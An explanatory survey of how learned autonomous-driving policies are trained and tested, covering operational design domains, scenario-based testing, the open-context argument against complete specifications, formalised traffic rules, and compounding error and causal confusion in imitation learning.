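# Testing learned driving policies in situations that no specification can list

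## Learned driving policies and the terms used to test them

A learned driving policy is a program that determines how a car moves and that learned to do so from examples of driving or by trial and error, instead of following rules that engineers wrote. Its input is sensor data, or a description of the scene that other software has made from sensor data. Its output is a path for the car to follow, or direct commands to the steering, throttle and brake. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to ALVINN, a 1988 system in which a small neural network turned input from a camera and a laser range finder into steering.

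Engineers can work out what ordinary driving software will do at a flooded junction by reading its rules, but with a learned policy they have to put a real or simulated car there and observe it. Traffic also produces more situations than anyone can list, so most of the terms below describe which situations a test included and which it left out.

### From sensors to steering

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, set out the usual inputs: images from perhaps six to eight cameras around the car, a cloud of three-dimensional points from lidar (a laser scanner), and the car's own speed, acceleration and steering angle. Some policies also accept a written instruction, such as an order to turn left at the next junction. A common output is a list of waypoints,

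a_t = {(x₁, y₁), …, (x_Φ, y_Φ)},

where a_t is the policy's action at time t and each pair of coordinates is a position that the car should reach at one of the next Φ time steps. A separate controller then works out the steering and braking that will get it there. Other policies give the steering angle, throttle and brake directly. That saves a controller, but as Chen and colleagues note, the network then adapts itself to one vehicle's dynamics and transfers poorly to another vehicle.

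Driving systems differ in how they turn sensor data into a driving plan. In a modular system, one component detects objects, another predicts where they will go, and a planner, often built from written rules, chooses the path. Engineers can inspect what each component passes to the next, but a detection mistake also affects the later components. An end-to-end model turns raw sensor data into a plan, and training adjusts the whole model at once to improve its driving. Some end-to-end models still contain recognisable detection and prediction stages.

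Vision-language-action models are the most recent family of learned driving policies. Their developers take a large model that handles both images and text and add a component that converts its internal representation into driving actions. In some designs the large model produces the path itself. In others it works slowly, giving advice in words or in a coded form, while a faster planner does the second-by-second driving. *ExploreVLA* (2026) traces the development of these models up to Alpamayo-R1, which ties a written chain of causes to the path it predicts. Developers hope that broad knowledge of the world will help in rare situations, where earlier end-to-end models were fragile, but this still needs to be tested. *ExploreVLA* also points out that most of these models still learn mainly from text descriptions and recorded paths, which provide rather little information for training.

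### Two ways to train a policy

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to reproduce what an expert did. The training data consist of pairs (s, a), where s is the state of the car and its surroundings at some moment and a is the action the expert took. Training adjusts the policy's parameters θ to reduce the average loss

E₍s,a₎ [ ℓ(π_θ(s), a) ],

where π_θ(s) is the action the policy would take in state s and ℓ measures how far that lies from the expert's action. Nobody has to write a formula for good driving, which is much of the method's appeal. But the loss counts only states that occur in the recordings, and it treats them as independent of each other. On the road each action helps to determine the next state, so small mistakes can grow (compounding error).

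In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards actions that bring more reward over time. The reward might rise with progress along the route and fall sharply after a collision. Since the policy has to try bad actions to learn that they are bad, nearly all of this work takes place in simulators. Chen and colleagues warn that simple rewards can encourage risky driving. When they revised their survey in August 2024, they knew of no end-to-end policy trained purely by reinforcement learning that matched the best policies trained by imitation. Developers have since combined the two methods. For example, AutoVLA, one of the vision-language-action models that Hu and colleagues cover, uses reinforcement learning to tune a model that has already learned from examples.

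### Context, design domain and scenario

Context means everything around the car that could change what it does or should do, including the road, the weather, the light, other road users, and local rules and customs. A specification states explicitly where a system may drive and how it must behave there.

According to the ISO 34501 definition given in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025), a system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions for which engineers designed it, including limits on place, weather and time of day, and any features of road or traffic that must be present or absent. ISO 34503 sorts these conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as other traffic. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), ISO 34503 also distinguishes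 the ODD, which covers conditions the vehicle can handle, from the target operational domain, which covers the place where somebody wants to use it. A car designed for dry motorways has the same ODD in Phoenix and Oslo, but that ODD matches the conditions in Oslo much less well.

An operational design domain (ODD) sets the conditions in which a system may drive, such as motorways in rain, but not what the system must be able to do there. To address this gap, *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) pairs each behaviour with a context and a measure of success, for example a lane change in rain at 105 km/h with a target gap of two seconds. The paper lists 21 behaviours and states that the list is incomplete. It also separates traffic law, which testers can mostly check, from courtesy and predictability, which other drivers expect and which are much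 harder to write down.

A scenario describes a stretch of traffic over time. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) introduced the three levels of detail that most later work uses to describe scenarios.

A functional scenario describes a driving situation in words. For example, the car under test, which testers call the ego vehicle, drives at constant speed in its lane, and a car from the next lane moves in ahead of it. Engineers can use this description to discuss hazards, but a simulator cannot run it.

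A logical scenario replaces the verbal description with quantities and gives each a range. *The ConScenD Dataset* (Tenbrock, König and colleagues, 2021) describes the cut-in with nine quantities, including both cars' starting speeds, the distance between them, the side the other car comes from and the distance it travels while changing lanes. A tester might let the ego speed range from 30 to 60 km/h and the distance between the cars from 3 to 40 metres.

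A concrete scenario fixes every value. For example, the ego vehicle drives at 55 km/h and another car comes from the left, 8 metres ahead, at 45 km/h. Only concrete scenarios can run as tests, and a continuous range of values contains infinitely many of them. A concrete scenario becomes a test case once someone adds pass and fail criteria, such as a rule that the cars must not touch.

Testers can take parameter values for a test scenario from real traffic. Tenbrock and colleagues searched drone recordings of German motorways for cut-ins at speeds relevant to UN Regulation 157, the approval rules for automated lane keeping. They found 136, eight of which began with less than 5 metres between the cars. The recordings contain no accidents, so testers can learn from them how drivers commonly behave, but very little about the most dangerous things drivers do.

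A pass rate depends partly on which quantities are used to describe the scenario. Regulation 157 describes a cut-in as if the intruding car held its speed, but a real driver may brake after moving over. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) took 362 recorded cut-ins, gave each ten different starting gaps, and ran four simple driver models through both the recorded motion and the simplified versions. The simplification significantly affected which runs failed, and the size of the effect varied with the driver model and the pass criterion.

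### Four ways the road can differ from the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it encounters later. A situation is in-distribution if it resembles the training data and out-of-distribution if it does not. Either term is clear only if the writer says in what respect the situation is being compared. For example, a foggy morning on a familiar street is out-of-distribution in appearance but in-distribution in every other way.

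A shift in appearance, such as night, rain or a new camera, changes the sensor data while the road and traffic stay the same. A shift in road layout changes the geometry the policy has to drive through, as when a policy trained on right-angled junctions reaches a five-armed roundabout. Other road users' behaviour can also shift, even on a street the policy has driven many times. For example, drivers may be less willing to leave a gap for a merging car in one city than in another.

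The remaining shift comes from the policy's own errors. Suppose the expert always drove in the middle of the lane. If the policy drifts half a metre towards the kerb, the recordings contain no example of how to recover, even though nothing outside the car has changed. Testers miss this shift most easily because it appears only when the policy is driving.

In practice the shifts occur together. Moving a policy to a new city usually changes the buildings, junctions and drivers at once, so a tester cannot tell from a lower score alone which of them caused the drop.

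### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the policy receives recorded sensor data and proposes a path, which the tester compares with the path the human driver took. The proposed path does not affect the data that follows, because it is already recorded. Such tests are cheap and use real traffic, but they have two weaknesses, which Chen and colleagues describe. First, merging now or a moment later is often equally safe, but the policy scores worse if its choice differs from the human's. Second, because the recording always returns the car to the human's path, the test cannot show whether the policy can recover from its own drift.

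In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions determine what it encounters next, either in a simulator or on a real road. *Toward a Full-Stack Co-Simulation Platform for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) gives the example of a cut-in. In the recording, the other car began its manoeuvre 7 metres from the ego vehicle. When the driving software Apollo controlled the ego vehicle in simulation, it detected the other car and slowed, so the distance was about 36 metres and the test was much easier. A tester who wants the 7-metre case has to make the other car wait until the gap reaches 7 metres, which is roughly how Tenbrock and colleagues set up theirs.

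Closed-loop simulation only approximates real images, traffic and vehicle physics, so a policy that drives well in simulation may not drive well on the street. Chen and colleagues still recommend a realistic closed-loop test wherever one is available, because better open-loop scores are not conclusive evidence of better driving.

### Where learned policies drive now

The important distinction is whether someone in the car supervises the driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) reserves the term "automated driving system" for levels 3 to 5, where the system performs the complete driving task while it is engaged. At level 2, the car may steer, brake and change lanes, but the driver must watch throughout and step in when needed. Level 2 systems are already in customers' cars, and *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes*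 (2025) reports on trials of their lane changes in live traffic. A driverless car's system needs a fallback, which is what it does when it cannot continue normally, such as slowing, stopping or requesting remote human help.

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, had opened its driverless service in 14 US cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). In late October it announced nearly 250 more square miles across five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Service in new places still begins with people at the wheel. In Germany, for example,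 Waymo plans to map a city's streets and test there with specialist drivers first (Digital Journal, 2026, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*). These figures describe whole systems and do not separate the learned parts of the software from any rules written around them.

UN News (2026) reported in June that new international rules require automated driving systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must provide evidence of this from simulation, track tests and trials on real roads.

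### What each kind of evidence can answer

Training may produce many models that score equally on held-out data (examples kept back from training) but behave differently elsewhere. This is called underspecification, and theory can explain why it happens. A simulator lets a tester add rain and change nothing else, so the tester can identify which change causes a failure. With recorded drives from an unfamiliar city, testers can use real sensor data to measure the generalisation gap, which is the drop in score from in-distribution to out-of-distribution tests. By repeating one situation in physical trials, they can measure how much a car's behaviour varies when its surroundings barely change.

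Other methods deal with what the tests left out. Scenario coverage is the share of a defined set of situations that tests or data include. Missing mass is the probability that the next situation is of a type not yet seen, and statisticians can estimate it from how often new types appear. Failure search looks for crashes within a given range of scenarios and, if those scenarios are assigned probabilities, can estimate how often the crashes would happen. Crash records count the crashes that happen in traffic, but only once the cars are on the road. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all testing and fixes. Anyone deciding on a release has to judge it before most crash records exist.

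## Why a specification cannot list every driving situation

*On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (Poddey, Brade and colleagues, 2019) argues that nobody can list every situation a car could meet in public traffic, along with the right behaviour in each. Such a list would allow the most direct test before release, which is to check the car's behaviour in each situation one by one. All four authors worked at Bosch, a large supplier of car parts.

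### The open-context argument

Developers have to describe a system's purpose (say, driving itself on a motorway), the context in which it must achieve that purpose (German motorways in daytime), and the realised system (the actual hardware and software). Poddey and colleagues say that nobody can describe any of these completely, and that each description depends on the other two.

A public road has endlessly many features, and they interact. An engineer can list low sun, wet asphalt and a white lorry separately without ever considering what happens when all three occur together.

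A short rule can cover infinitely many situations: "never exceed 60 km/h" applies on every road and in all weather. The number of situations therefore does not by itself make a specification impossible. Describing the intended behaviour is harder. People can usually say how a car should behave once someone shows them a particular situation, but they cannot go through all the relevant situations in advance. So they write general statements, such as "pass obstacles safely", which cover every situation but are so vague that two engineers can build different behaviour from the same statement.

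The system as built is hard to describe because its behaviour comes from many components acting together and can differ from what its engineers expect. This is especially true of a learned policy, because nobody wrote down its behaviour.

The conditions that matter also depend on how the car is built. Metal structures near the road may matter if the car uses radar, but heat radiation may not matter unless the car has a heat sensor or the heat disturbs some other part. Developers therefore cannot finish the list of relevant conditions before they build the car, because a new sensor brings new conditions. Statistical testing has this problem too, because test drives can be representative only with respect to the features that affect this particular car, and nobody has a full list of those.

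Finally, the driving environment changes after release. New kinds of vehicle appear and road users pick up new habits, so even a list that was complete on release day would go out of date.

If these premises hold, every specification is a simplified model, and its writers made some of its assumptions without noticing. The premises look very plausible for a city street but are much weaker for a fenced test track, which matters for one of the objections below.

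### What developers stated and what they meant

Poddey and colleagues distinguish the purpose that developers state from what those developers, their customers or society intended. Verification tests a system against the stated purpose, while validation tests whether it does what people intended. A car can pass verification and still fail validation.

Suppose a specification requires the car to stop for any pedestrian on a marked crossing, and the car does so in a thousand tests. Then a child crosses two metres to one side of the markings, and the car drives on. The car has complied with the specification, even though the rule is meant to protect pedestrians. Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024) discuss a similar crossing in *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*. They point out that an adult outside the markings will probably wait for the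 car, while a child may believe that they have right of way. Someone has to decide whether to assume that a pedestrian there will behave like the adult or the child.

A failure caused by a situation missing from the specification is systematic, unlike a randomly broken wire, so every car with the same software has the same fault. More testing may not reveal it, because testers usually derive their tests from the same model of the world that produced the specification. If nobody thought of children beside a crossing, no test includes them, and a thousand passed tests look like evidence of safety. Poddey and colleagues consider this misleading evidence worse than none. Adding detail later does not fix the omission, because everything engineers derive from an incomplete requirement is missing the same case. They have to return to the step where the case was left out.

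### Training data in place of a specification

When a system learns from examples, nobody has to write the rules. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) describes this as a strength of neural networks, which suit tasks that people cannot specify in detail. But the examples must then serve as the specification, and Salay and Czarnecki (2018) argue in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that they cannot do so.

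Salay and Czarnecki give the pedestrian as an example of something that is hard to specify. A programmer cannot implement "a person on foot", and the definition does not settle whether someone pushing a bicycle or kneeling to tie a shoe counts. They cite evidence that rules capture such human categories only in part and that people need examples as well, which is a good reason to use training data for recognising pedestrians.

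A training set is necessarily incomplete because it contains only particular cases, whereas a rule such as "Stop for every pedestrian" also covers pedestrians whom nobody has ever filmed. Nothing guarantees that the training set represents what the car will meet, and dangerous cases may be scarce in it because they are rare on the road. A good match between a model and its training data does not verify the model, because training is meant to produce that match. Even a much better data set would not determine which of many possible models training returns, a problem called underspecification.

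Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how many of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262, a standard for malfunctions in car electronics and software, still apply without a specification. They weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it and found that only about half still apply, even on the generous assumption that engineers can interpret the model's inner workings.

A partial specification can still catch some errors. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) suggests that if every pedestrian is less than 9 feet tall, software can reject any "pedestrian" taller than that. This is a sensible way to filter out false detections, but it doesn't help when the system fails to detect a pedestrian.

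### Writing one overtaking rule precisely

Traffic law is difficult to use as a specification because some rules that make sense to people are hard to turn into something a machine can interpret. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Rule 163 in the UK's official Highway Code, which tells drivers to return to the left after overtaking "as soon as you can but do not cut in" (*Using the road (159 to 203)*).

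Let g be the gap between the back of the overtaking car and the front of the vehicle it has passed. "Do not cut in" sets a minimum, g ≥ g_min. "As soon as you can" limits how long the driver may stay out after reaching g_min. The rule specifies neither limit, and g_min cannot be a constant, because a gap that is ample in front of a parked van may be far too small in front of a moving lorry on a wet road. If there is a second cyclist 50 metres further on, moving in and straight out again fits the words of the rule, but many drivers would stay out.

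In *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking*, Harper, Chance and colleagues (2021) worked through this kind of translation for Rules 162 and 163. They rewrote each clause as a question, turned the question into logic that a computer can check against driving data, and reviewed the result by hand. A single rule can easily need five to ten checks.

One clause of Rule 163 tells drivers not to get too close to the vehicle they intend to overtake. It contains no distance, so Harper and colleagues chose the stopping distance, which they estimated from the Highway Code's own table:

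SD = 0.300v + (0.058 − 0.011v + 0.015v²).

Here v is the speed in miles per hour and SD is in metres. The term 0.300v is the distance the car covers while the driver reacts, and the part in brackets is the braking distance. At 30 mph the total is about 22 metres.

The question concerns the moment when the car begins to cross the centre line, but its logical version applies whenever the car overlaps that line. Taken literally, the logical version therefore also applies as the car returns to its lane, when the other vehicle is behind it. A car that pulled in 15 metres ahead at 30 mph would fail a check that was meant to detect following too closely. Even when careful people translate a rule into logic, a single clause can differ from what they meant.

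Other clauses were harder to check. Rule 162 requires the road to be "sufficiently clear ahead" before a driver overtakes, and to test this Harper and colleagues had to model the whole manoeuvre. The length of clear road needed depends on the speeds of three vehicles and on driving style, since a relaxed overtake needs more road than an urgent one. A check that assumes the relaxed style may fail a car that overtakes safely in less space. Harper and colleagues did not attempt clauses about the driver's thinking, such as the advice not to assume that you can follow another overtaking car, because an outside observer cannot measure assumptions.

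The rule has also changed since Harper and colleagues quoted it. Their version gave no clearances, but the Highway Code now recommends leaving at least 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist at up to 30 mph, and passing horses at under 10 mph with at least 2 metres of space. Those numbers are easy to program. At higher speeds, though, drivers should give cyclists "more space", with no figure, and "cut in" is still as vague as it was.

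### Excluded, described and undescribed variation

It helps to sort the variation in traffic by what a specification can do about it.

An operational design domain excludes some driving situations. A car designed for dry motorways does not have to drive well in snow. But snow can start halfway through a journey, so the car still has to recognise it and respond safely. This may be easier than driving well in snow, but it also needs testing.

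Testers can describe and sample other kinds of variation. For a cut-in, for example, they can sample the speeds and gaps and measure how much of the range they have covered. They will miss some rare combinations, but they know which ones they have not tried.

Traffic also varies in ways that nobody has described. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) mentions automated vehicles in the United States that got stuck in unfinished concrete or failed to clear the way for emergency vehicles. A specification could list roadworks and still omit the possibility that a smooth grey surface is wet concrete. The paper describes real traffic as an open long tail, in which some situations are very frequent, many are rare, and others are new. Even thorough sampling of cut-ins teaches testers almost nothing about how a driving policy will handle wet concrete.

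Situations can leave the undescribed class. Once a car has got stuck in wet concrete, engineers can describe that situation and then exclude it or test for it. All three objections below amount to the claim that developers can empty the undescribed class or safely ignore it.

### Is a narrow enough domain sufficient?

A specification can sometimes list every situation if the driving domain is narrow enough. A slow shuttle on a fenced route with no other traffic leaves very little to describe, and the open-context argument is not about such places. Narrowing the domain also helps on public roads. Abeywickrama and colleagues observe that most systems being considered for deployment rely on a carefully limited domain to keep specification manageable.

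A domain description contains only the conditions that its writers thought of. "Dry motorway in daylight" excludes snow and night but still covers everything else that can happen there, such as a ladder falling off a van. *Setting AI in context* (2022), a case study of how developers define a car's context and domain, reports that developers find it hard to know when a description captures everything relevant, mainly because no standard method exists for deciding this. Narrowing the domain reduces the number of undescribed situations, but developers still do not know how many remain.

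### Can engineers complete the formal traffic rules over time?

This objection is stronger, because work on formalising traffic rules has made real progress. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes machine-readable versions of the traffic rules of various countries. Some earlier projects were tiny, such as one described in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021), which covered three German overtaking rules. In *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) went through all 307 rules of the Highway Code by hand and wrote 313 rules in Prolog, a programming language for logic. Formal rules are also useful for testing. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) notes that temporal logic, which expresses conditions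 over time, lets testers measure whether a car complied and by what margin.

Still, the Prolog version of the rule on fog says that the car must turn on its headlights if it believes that visibility is seriously reduced, which leaves another part of the car to make that vague judgement. Collenette and colleagues did not check whether their rules conflict. They also note that a car could follow the rules exactly and still alarm people. For example, Rule 113 allows drivers to switch off their headlights at night on lit streets.

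*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) covers only German dual carriageways and leaves out signs, lane markings, breakdowns and poor visibility. Even so, the duty to keep right has exceptions for dense traffic, built-up areas and roads with three or more lanes, and Esterle and colleagues found no figure for "dense" that an automated car could use. Drivers may overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed. Courts had set the difference at 10 km/h for lorries, so they used the same figure for cars. They also found a contradiction. Traffic on the main carriageway has right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the next lane must let others in by turns, and the law does not make this an exception to the right of way.

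Language models now do part of the translation. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 twenty rules that German courts had derived from a single road marking, the solid white line. Their best method got 15 right. When a rule used open-ended terms, the model often wrote a condition such as "safe distance" without giving it a value. A newer model would probably get more than 15 right, but no model can find a threshold in a text that does not contain one. The need for twenty court-made rules for one marking also suggests that the law gets its detail case by case, after something has happened.

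Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* that traffic rules differ between places and change on set dates. Their system labels Chinese traffic provisions with the kinds of scenario they apply to. It found about 95% of the correct labels, and about 76% of the labels it assigned were correct. That could save experts a lot of work, but they would still have to check the results.

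More formal rules will come, and testers should use them, but they will not add up to a complete specification, partly because some traffic rules are deliberately vague. Salem and colleagues argue that translating such a rule directly into mathematics adds assumptions about the situation, which are then hidden in the formula. Even a finished digital code would list only a car's duties, not the situations in which it has to carry them out.

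### Do only foreseeable situations need covering?

Salem and colleagues accept that developers can never fully define the operating conditions at design time, so developers have to make assumptions about the foreseeable ones and should write them down. This is reasonable as a rule about responsibility, because it seems unfair to blame developers for what nobody could have foreseen.

It is much weaker as a claim about safety, because the car will meet unforeseen situations whether or not anyone is to blame for them. What a team foresees also depends on the model of the world that shaped its specification, so the team is likely to overlook the same situations that the specification omits.

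Poddey and colleagues recommend that cars monitor the assumptions behind their design, before and after release. If a specification assumes that nobody walks on the motorway, the car can report every pedestrian it detects there, and developers can learn that the assumption is false before anyone gets hurt. This works only for assumptions that somebody noticed. Poddey and colleagues concede that developers discover a fault in the other assumptions only when it causes serious harm.

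They think a "perfectly valid" system, which carries no risk at all, is impossible in an open context. Their goal is a "valid" system, which carries no unreasonable risk. Their argument that no list of situations can be complete therefore does not rule out releasing a car whose risk is acceptable. A situation missing from the specification adds little risk if it is very rare, or if the car happens to slow down and stop safely in it. To judge that risk, testers need to know how often such situations arise and what the policy does in them.

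## Why policies trained on examples fail away from those examples

A learned driving policy that copies an expert almost perfectly on recorded drives can still fail in situations that nobody described, for three reasons. Its small mistakes can carry it into states that the expert never visited. It may have learned to respond to something that accompanies the right action but isn't the reason for it. It may also be one of many policies that fit the recordings equally well, selected more or less by chance during training. These problems need different tests, and more recordings help with only some of them.

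### How small mistakes grow

Suppose a drive lasts H steps (the horizon) and, in states that the expert visits, a policy picks a different action from the expert with probability ε at each step. Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell showed in 2010 that the expected number of steps on which the car does not do what the expert would have done grows at most in proportion to min{H, εH²}. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a short informal derivation.

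To make its first mistake at step t, the policy has to get t − 1 steps right and then one wrong, which happens with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). In the worst case the mistake takes the car somewhere unfamiliar and it never gets back, so it loses all the remaining H − t + 1 steps. Adding up these losses gives

Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) (H − t + 1) ≤ min{H, εH²},

where the sum runs from t = 1 to t = H. A drive cannot lose more than its H steps, which explains the H on the right. The εH² is there because the policy has H chances to make its first mistake, each with a probability of at most ε and a cost of at most H.

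With ε = 0.0001 and H = 1,000 (100 seconds of driving at ten decisions a second), the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%. For a car that never recovers, the bound on the expected loss is 100 steps. The sum itself is about 48, because a first mistake falls on average about halfway through the drive. For a car that recovers at once, the expected loss is εH = 0.1 steps. Doubling the length of the drive raises the expected loss from about 48 to about 187 steps for the car that never recovers, and from 0.1 to 0.2 steps for the car that recovers at once.

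Both cars have the same ε, so an open-loop test on the expert's recordings would give them the same score. To tell them apart, a tester has to let them drive, preferably on long routes, and should start some runs half a metre from the middle of the lane or at a slight angle to it.

### Training on the policy's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which adds the missing examples of recovery to the training data. Developers first train a policy on the expert's drives. Then the policy drives, and the expert labels each state the policy reaches with the action they would have taken there. The developers add these labeled states to the data, retrain on everything, and repeat.

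Apart from a constant, this changes the bound to

extra cost ≤ uHε.

Here ε is the error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. If the expert can recover within ten steps, u is about 10, and the bound for the example above is 10 × 1,000 × 0.0001 = 1 step. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the drive, u is as large as H, and the bound goes back to 100 steps.

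DAgger helps where recovery is possible. A car that has drifted towards the kerb can steer back, but a car that has pulled out in front of a lorry may have no good action left. *How to Guide Your Learner* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about risky environments in general. It also notes a practical problem with human experts, who have to say what they would do while the policy controls the car. This can be dangerous, and the labels are probably worse because the experts do not feel the effect of their own actions.

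Developers have since found ways to avoid the labelling. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) lists driving policies trained by reinforcement learning, which needs hand-written rewards instead of an expert, and others tuned on their own simulated drives.

No method can avoid the H² in every problem, though. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that for any way of learning from N demonstrations in a world with |S| states, there is some problem where the expected loss is at least of the order of |S|H²/N. This holds even if the learner can question the expert throughout N drives, because in a state it has never visited, the learner knows neither what the expert would do nor where any action leads. For a learner that knows exactly how actions change the world, and an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, they found a method whose loss grows with H^1.5 at most. These results are consistent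 with the DAgger bound, which improves on H² only where mistakes are easy to undo.

### When the length of the drive matters less

The lower bound treats every state as a separate thing to learn. A neural network uses the same parameters in all of them, so what it learns on one straight road carries over to the next. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this can make a large difference. With probability at least 1 − δ, their version of behaviour cloning satisfies

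loss ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where R is the largest total reward a drive can earn, |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from, and n is the number of demonstrations. H does not appear. If each step can earn one point, R equals H and the loss grows in proportion to H, which is still much better than H².

Foster and colleagues get this improvement by bounding the chance that the policy departs from the expert at any point in a whole drive (the 9.5% in the example). They show that this chance need not rise with the number of steps. They also trained policies for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found that longer episodes did not make the imitation worse.

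They need several assumptions:

- The expert's own policy is among those that training can choose.
- The expert always acts the same way in the same state. Without this, the loss falls only with the square root of n.
- Training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action.
- The policy shares its parameters across time steps. If it has a separate rule for every step, the loss can grow with H² again, in agreement with Rajaraman and colleagues.

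Driving probably violates the first two. Human drivers vary, and they use mirrors, memory and sounds that a camera-based policy may not have. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) found that when no available policy matches the expert exactly, behaviour cloning's error can grow with H again, even if one of the available policies would have stayed close to the expert for the whole drive. Other estimation methods avoid this in principle, but they need impractical amounts of computation.

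### When steering is continuous

An Atari player chooses between a few buttons, so a learned policy can match the expert exactly. But a steering angle can take any value, so a learned driving policy will nearly always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that these errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, H. For example, if a deviation of one centimetre grows by 5% per step, it reaches 1.3 metres after 100 steps.

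A learned policy can fail this way even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves and the expert acts smoothly and predictably. In the proof, the recordings fit two possible worlds, and the expert's corrections in one would make the other unstable. A policy that copies the expert closely has to correct errors in some particular way, and in one of the worlds its corrections make the errors larger. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a system, applying no control eventually did better than every learned policy they tried.

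This result proves that such problems exist but does not show that driving is one of them. It also covers only policies that choose each action smoothly from the current state, with at most some random noise that does not depend on the state. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that two common practices avoid the exponential growth. One is action chunking, in which the policy carries out several actions before using new observations. It works when the system is stable by itself, for instance because a lower-level controller keeps the car on its planned path. A policy that outputs waypoints could use action chunking only if the car follows several waypoints before replanning, which also delays its response to a pedestrian.

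If the system is not stable by itself, learning from ordinary expert drives can fail whatever the method. Zhang and colleagues' other remedy is to add random disturbances to the expert's actions during recording, so that the data include the expert's corrections. Unlike DAgger, this does not require the expert to return to label the policy's mistakes.

### Learning the wrong cue

A policy trained on examples can respond to a correlate of the expert's action instead of its cause, which is called causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a policy that learns to brake from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so the policy can learn to brake when the light is on. When the policy drives, nobody else presses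 the pedal, so the light stays off and the car does not brake for a pedestrian.

One sign of this problem is that a policy drives worse when given more information. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, in which one policy received the car's past positions and an otherwise identical policy did not. The policy with the history predicted held-out expert actions better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but it drove only a little over half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, so the difference in distance is more convincing.

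The best-known driving case is the inertia problem, which Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found in the open-source driving simulator CARLA and described in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. Their model is now several generations old. The policy received one camera image, a navigation command and the car's speed, which it needed because a single image does not show how fast the car is moving. In the recordings, a car standing at a red light was nearly always still standing a moment later, so low speed was an excellent predictor of not accelerating. When the policy was driving, it would stop for a good reason and then remain stopped because its speed was zero.

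Codevilla and colleagues counted the runs in which the car stood still, with no throttle applied, for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures rose as they added training data. To reduce them, they also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image, which encouraged it to learn visual signs of speed such as free space ahead. In an unfamiliar town and weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but some cars still got stuck. Their recordings already included noise on the expert's controls, a standard remedy for compounding error, but it had not prevented this failure.

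Researchers disagree about what to call such failures. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) attributes them to feedback, because the policy's past actions affect its later inputs, while *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) treats the inertia problem as causal confusion. The difference matters little to a tester, because under both explanations the correlation holds in the recordings but no longer holds once the policy drives.

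Newer models have similar problems. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) reports that the planning part of end-to-end models can rely on the car's own motion and ignore much of the scene. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) reports that models can get competitive driving scores from the car's own status and navigation information alone. It also says that it is unclear whether the gains from vision-language models come from causal reasoning or from new language-based shortcuts.

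To detect causal confusion, a tester has to change the suspected cue while keeping the real reason for the action unchanged. *CausalVAD* (2026) does this by giving the policy a false speed, either zero or 100 metres per second, while the rest of its input shows ordinary driving. This kind of test works only for cues that somebody suspects. A closed-loop test can reveal a cue nobody thought of, but only if the route includes a situation where relying on that cue causes a visible error.

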